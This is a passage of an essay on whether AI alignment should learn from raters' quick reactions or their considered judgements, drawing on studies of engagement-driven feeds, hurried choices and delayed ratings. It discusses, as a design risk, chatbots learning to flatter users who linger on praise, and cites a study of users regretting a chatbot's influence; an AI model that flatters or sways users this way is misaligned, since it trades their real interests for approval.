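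Someone who defends training on reactions might think this story supports their view. An eye-tracker would presumably have caught the polite boy looking at the large apple, revealing a taste that his choice would have hidden. But he also cares about being someone who leaves the larger apple for others. An assistant that followed his gaze and always handed him the large one would satisfy his taste but override that commitment.

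### Inferring what people want from what they do

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they have been buying only small bags, but the pantry orders larger and larger ones. It predicts the owner's eating well, but the owner wanted it to learn their preferences.

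They call this an inversion problem. The developer wants to know a mental state but has data only on behaviour, and so must infer the state from the behaviour. Similarly, a submarine's sonar calculates distance from the return time of an echo, which requires knowing how fast sound travels through water. More echoes can't replace that knowledge, just as more data on eating will improve predictions of eating without revealing which snacks the owner regrets.

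Researchers have used gaze in this way to explain clicks on search results, without treating a look as approval. People click on results near the top of a page partly because of their position. Researchers measured this effect with eye-tracking, and search engines could then give less credit to a click on the first result.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) mathematically models someone reading a stream of posts. The reader has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a thoughtful side, "system 2". System 1 reacts first to each post, and with probability p it makes the reader go on to the next one without deliberating. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to keep reading. System 2 gets a value v from each post while it is interested, and after each post its interest continues with probability q. Reading each post also means giving up W,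 the value of what the reader could otherwise have done in that time.

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the reader gains v − W from each. System 1 then keeps them reading for another p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring nothing and cost W each. So

items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the reader stays away. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give:

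| Chance that an item hooks system 1 (p) | Items read per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the reader quits) | 0 |

Between the first and third rows, reading time rises by 80% and the benefit falls by 80%. A platform that maximised reading time would raise p to five sixths, where the reader gets no benefit from the visit. If it raised p any further, the reader would go from spending the most time on the platform to leaving it.

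The reader also gets through 10 items if the content is better and p is 0 but q rises to 0.9, with a net benefit of 10 instead of 0. A platform that records only the number of items read can't tell these cases apart, even if it has no interest in advertising and wants to please its readers.

Content that grips system 1 isn't always bad in this model, because it may also be more valuable. If the value of an item is 2 + 0.8p, the net benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching 4.2 at p = 0.8.

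Kleinberg and colleagues assume the long-run self's point of view, so their model counts only system 2's benefit. The table therefore won't persuade someone who thinks the pleasure of the extra items should count too. The model also describes readers who are free to leave. Paid raters have to finish the task, so a developer who learned from their reading times wouldn't even get the late warning that quitting provides.

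### Experiments with hurried choices and social media

In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues tested whether an algorithm becomes more biased when it learns from more automatic behaviour. Crowdworkers on Prolific picked four films to watch from a list of 42. Each film came with a stranger's recommendation, and the researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones.

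| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 981 people: extra chance of picking a film from one's own group | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Places by which the algorithm favoured such films | About 1 | 2.7 |
| Second experiment, 753 white men: extra chance of picking a film from one's own group | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Places by which the algorithm favoured such films | 1.9 | 3.3 |

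The first experiment fits the theory, though the significance levels for the two figures suggest that the gap between 1.4 and 3.1 points could be chance. The second is harder to interpret because the algorithm trained on the hurried choices was more biased, even though neither group of men showed a statistically detectable bias in their own choices and the hurried group's was if anything smaller. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and makes a slight bias easier to detect. This can explain why a bias appeared in the rankings, but not why hurrying made it larger. Agan (2025) has registered a bigger repeat, also called *Automating Automaticity*, with two samples of 1,600 white men and a time limit of only one minute for some of them. The registry entry gives no results.

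The researchers also asked 662 American Facebook users to share their screens and say how much they wanted to see each post near the top of their News Feed. Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher, on average, than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. For 200 users in India, it ranked posts by friends of the same religion 1.11 places higher. The users themselves showed hardly any such preference in their ratings.

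Facebook's friend suggestions showed no detectable bias in either country, and Americans in a separate survey said they thought harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. This is what one would expect if the News Feed had learned from people's automatic behaviour. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and outsiders can't see what data either uses.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what they said they wanted. At the time, the algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed.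 They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the plain list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. Users preferred the plain list's political tweets to the algorithm's by 0.18 standard deviations, but across all tweets they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06. Engagement was therefore a fair guide to what people wanted from Twitter in general but a bad guide to which political tweets they wanted. Replies and retweets are deliberate acts, so the study can't show how well lingering alone would have predicted what users wanted.

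Milli and colleagues then worked out what each person would have seen if Twitter had ranked the same tweets, about twenty per person, by that person's stated preferences. Anger and partisanship fell, but partisanship fell mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. The remaining tweets were about as hostile to the other side as before. On Facebook, following stated preferences would have reduced people's bias towards their own race or religion, whereas on Twitter it seems to have increased their bias towards their own party. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate. The result might differ with a larger choice of tweets, including more civil ones from the other side.

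Both studies also treat a quick survey answer as the considered view. People gave these answers post by post, in sessions of about twenty tweets or up to sixty Facebook posts. They were stating their preferences, but hardly after long reflection.

### What more time changes

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a two-week study, eight people rated their own conversations with AI models both immediately and later. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings. Trust was the only rating that changed significantly (p = 0.045), and it mostly fell. This is weak evidence because the study had so few people and tested several ratings.

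The participants' reasons for changing their minds are more informative. Some had run the chatbot's code or tried out its ideas. Others had come across a Slack message or an article that made them reconsider. They had learned something they wouldn't have learned by rereading the answer for another five minutes. A vendor that wants reflective judgements of practical advice should therefore let raters test the advice, as well as giving them more time.

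*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of what they read. But among those with enough time, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for people who had no access to one. The researchers suggest that the first group relied on the model and paid less attention to where information came from. Raters who reflect with a chatbot's help may partly repeat the chatbot's output instead of giving their own judgment.

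Reflection can also replace one kind of judgement with another. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that people who have to wait before deciding whether someone broke a rule follow its wording more closely. Earlier research suggests that the delay lets them suppress an immediate moral response. Someone might first feel that an ambulance is allowed into a park that bans vehicles, then reason their way to the opposite answer, which is not obviously better.

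### Class, culture and fatigue

Critics of reflective judgement can argue that what people say after careful thought depends on their schooling, on what their neighbours consider respectable and on how tired they are. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that tastes people experience as their own closely follow their social class. A rater with a degree may easily write a confident paragraph about why an answer's tone is wrong, while a rater with less schooling may feel the same unease but be unable to defend it. If only judgements that raters can defend count, the first rater has more influence.

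Fatigue also affects experts who are thinking as hard as they can. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Reflection also takes time, so raters who depend on per-item pay lose income when they slow down to reflect.

In 1974 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed a famous example of a good impulse and a bad considered judgement. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, has learned that helping a slave escape is theft. He thinks it over and concludes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, but he can't do it. His sympathy is right, and the morality he reasons with comes from a slave-owning society.

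These objections show that reflective judgement is fallible, but they aren't a reason to prefer reactions in general. Class and culture shape what people flinch at as much as what they say, and fatigue shortens glances as well as deliberation. A practical advantage of reflection is that people can help correct it. Someone can show Huck that his premise is false, but a pause contains no premise to dispute. Because reflection can be corrected, a developer should also keep a record of the reaction. A conflict between sympathy and principle is a reason to re-examine the principle.

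### Four hard cases

Suppose a rater reading a chatbot's story stares for 20 seconds at a paragraph in which a man tortures a dog. A classifier that has learned that people read longer when they like an answer would score the story higher. But the rater might be horrified, checking the paragraph against the vendor's rules, or enjoying it. Even a camera that could detect disgust wouldn't show whether the rater liked the story, since people buy horror novels to be disgusted. The rater could explain by typing a few words. This ambiguity is a serious problem if the aim is to satisfy attention itself, but a minor one if the developer uses the long stare only as a cue to ask.

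The case for using unreflective reactions is stronger when the raters are experts. Suppose a carpet restorer is judging answers about the wool rug, and one recommends scrubbing it with washing soda. She feels at once that something is wrong, but the answer is clear and well organised and time is short, so she picks it. Her doubt was right, because alkaline cleaners damage wool. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that automatic responses can beat deliberate ones when people have had a lot of practice in a fairly predictable setting, as she has. Even so, the vendor learns most from her hesitation by giving her another five minutes. If it merely gave her slow click less weight, it wouldn't find out why she doubted the answer. A beginner might hesitate over the same answer only because they had never heard of washing soda.

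In another pair, both answers give the same correct advice, but one is in Scots because the user wrote in Scots. A rater from London picks the one in standard English within a second. A method that treats fast choices as strong preferences would give this one extra weight. If the rater would be embarrassed to learn why they had chosen so fast, their reflective judgement corrects the prejudice. But they might think about it for an hour and still say that Scots sounds uneducated. An ideal-adviser theorist can hope that full information would change the rater's mind, but it might not. More fundamentally, theories of what is good for a person can't settle this case, because the rater isn't the person who needs the answer in Scots.

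In the last case, a user shows a chatbot her short story. She reads its praise twice, smiling, but a week later she tells a friend she wishes it had said the ending doesn't work. This is the conflict Frankfurt described, and her later view is the better target for alignment because she wanted to become a better writer. Another user might write only for fun, want encouragement and have no regrets. Both would leave the same record of gaze and smiles, so a developer could tell them apart only by finding out what each thinks of her enjoyment of the praise.

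### Reactions as a guide to later judgement

The least demanding compromise is to use reactions only to predict what people will say on reflection. A developer might log cursor movements in a million conversations and ask 5,000 of the users a week later what they thought of the answer. It would then train a model to predict those users' opinions from their cursor movements and apply it to the remaining conversations.

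Agan and colleagues propose a version of this for social media. The platform uses a small survey to measure how far behaviour departs from stated preference for each kind of post, then corrects its rankings for similar posts. It doesn't have to know in advance who is likely to be biased. Without a survey, it can compare a more automatic behaviour, such as hovering over a post, with a more deliberate one, such as writing a comment. A large gap between them suggests that people engage with that kind of content more than they would like. One could compare a rater's gaze with their typed comment in the same way.

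The weakness of this approach is that many people may not answer the survey. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, the eight participants completed both ratings for only 39% of their conversations, even though they had volunteered. People who answer a message a week later may also differ from those who ignore it, and disappointed users may have switched to another service.

Some users reveal their later judgement unprompted by returning to the chatbot to complain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, looks for users who regret acting on a chatbot's guidance. It counts a remark such as "I'm so stupid" only if the user connects the regret to the AI's influence. This rule avoids blaming the chatbot for every bad decision, but it will miss people who never realised that the chatbot had influenced them.

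### Asking raters to endorse what they seem to like

A developer could also show the rater what it inferred from their behaviour and ask whether to train on it. At the end of a session, the screen might read, "You spent more time reading answers that praised you, and you picked seven out of ten of them. Should the chatbot learn to give more praise?" The rater could answer yes, no or not sure, and the developer would include the pattern in the training data only if the rater said yes.

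This turns Frankfurt's distinction into a procedure by asking people which of their desires they want to be effective. Unlike an ordinary consent form, it would also give raters some control over what a developer concludes from their pauses. Nobody seems to have tried it with chatbot raters.

The question tells raters what the developer measures, so those with money at stake could adjust their behaviour the next day. It may also influence their answers, because a rater who is told that they like praise might believe it even if the classifier is wrong. Mistakes would be common with a classifier that is right 64% of the time. A developer could estimate how often raters accept false patterns by occasionally showing them an invented one, provided it told them afterwards that the pattern was invented.

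Asking raters whether they endorse a reaction is also less useful for prejudice than for flattery. Most people would deny disliking a dialect, which gives the developer a fair reason to discard the pattern. But some would endorse the dislike, and the developer shouldn't follow that answer, even though it is clear.

### Roles and norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, whether reflective or not. Preferences change with time and context, and people adapt them to bad circumstances. Someone who has never had a fair wage may sincerely say that they don't want one. Giving people more information doesn't fully solve this, because some changes in what people value don't come from learning anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role.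 For a general chatbot, these are the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't pretend to be sure what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, avoids manipulating them and respects other people.

They add that developers already do something like this without saying so. A rater who compares two answers about cleaning a wool rug probably doesn't have a stained rug. The vendor has asked which answer is more helpful or truthful, so the rater is judging how well each answer meets that standard.

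If that is right, the case for reactions is much weaker. How much a rater enjoyed an answer is then irrelevant, just as a driving examiner's enjoyment of the ride is. The restorer's hesitation still matters because it is a sign that the answer fails the standard, but the Londoner's instant click against Scots does not, since a good assistant serves people who write in Scots as well as anyone else. Milli and colleagues had some success with a similar rule on Twitter. When two tweets tied on a user's stated preference, they put the less hostile one first. This greatly reduced hostility to the other side without showing users more tweets from their own side.

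This approach shifts the dispute to which standards to use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them, but at present the AI company or its vendor usually writes the guidelines, and raters learn them when they join a project. A guideline that asks for a "professional tone" could reintroduce the prejudice against Scots. A rater from Glasgow would then have to mark down the answer in Scots to keep their job, even if they preferred it.
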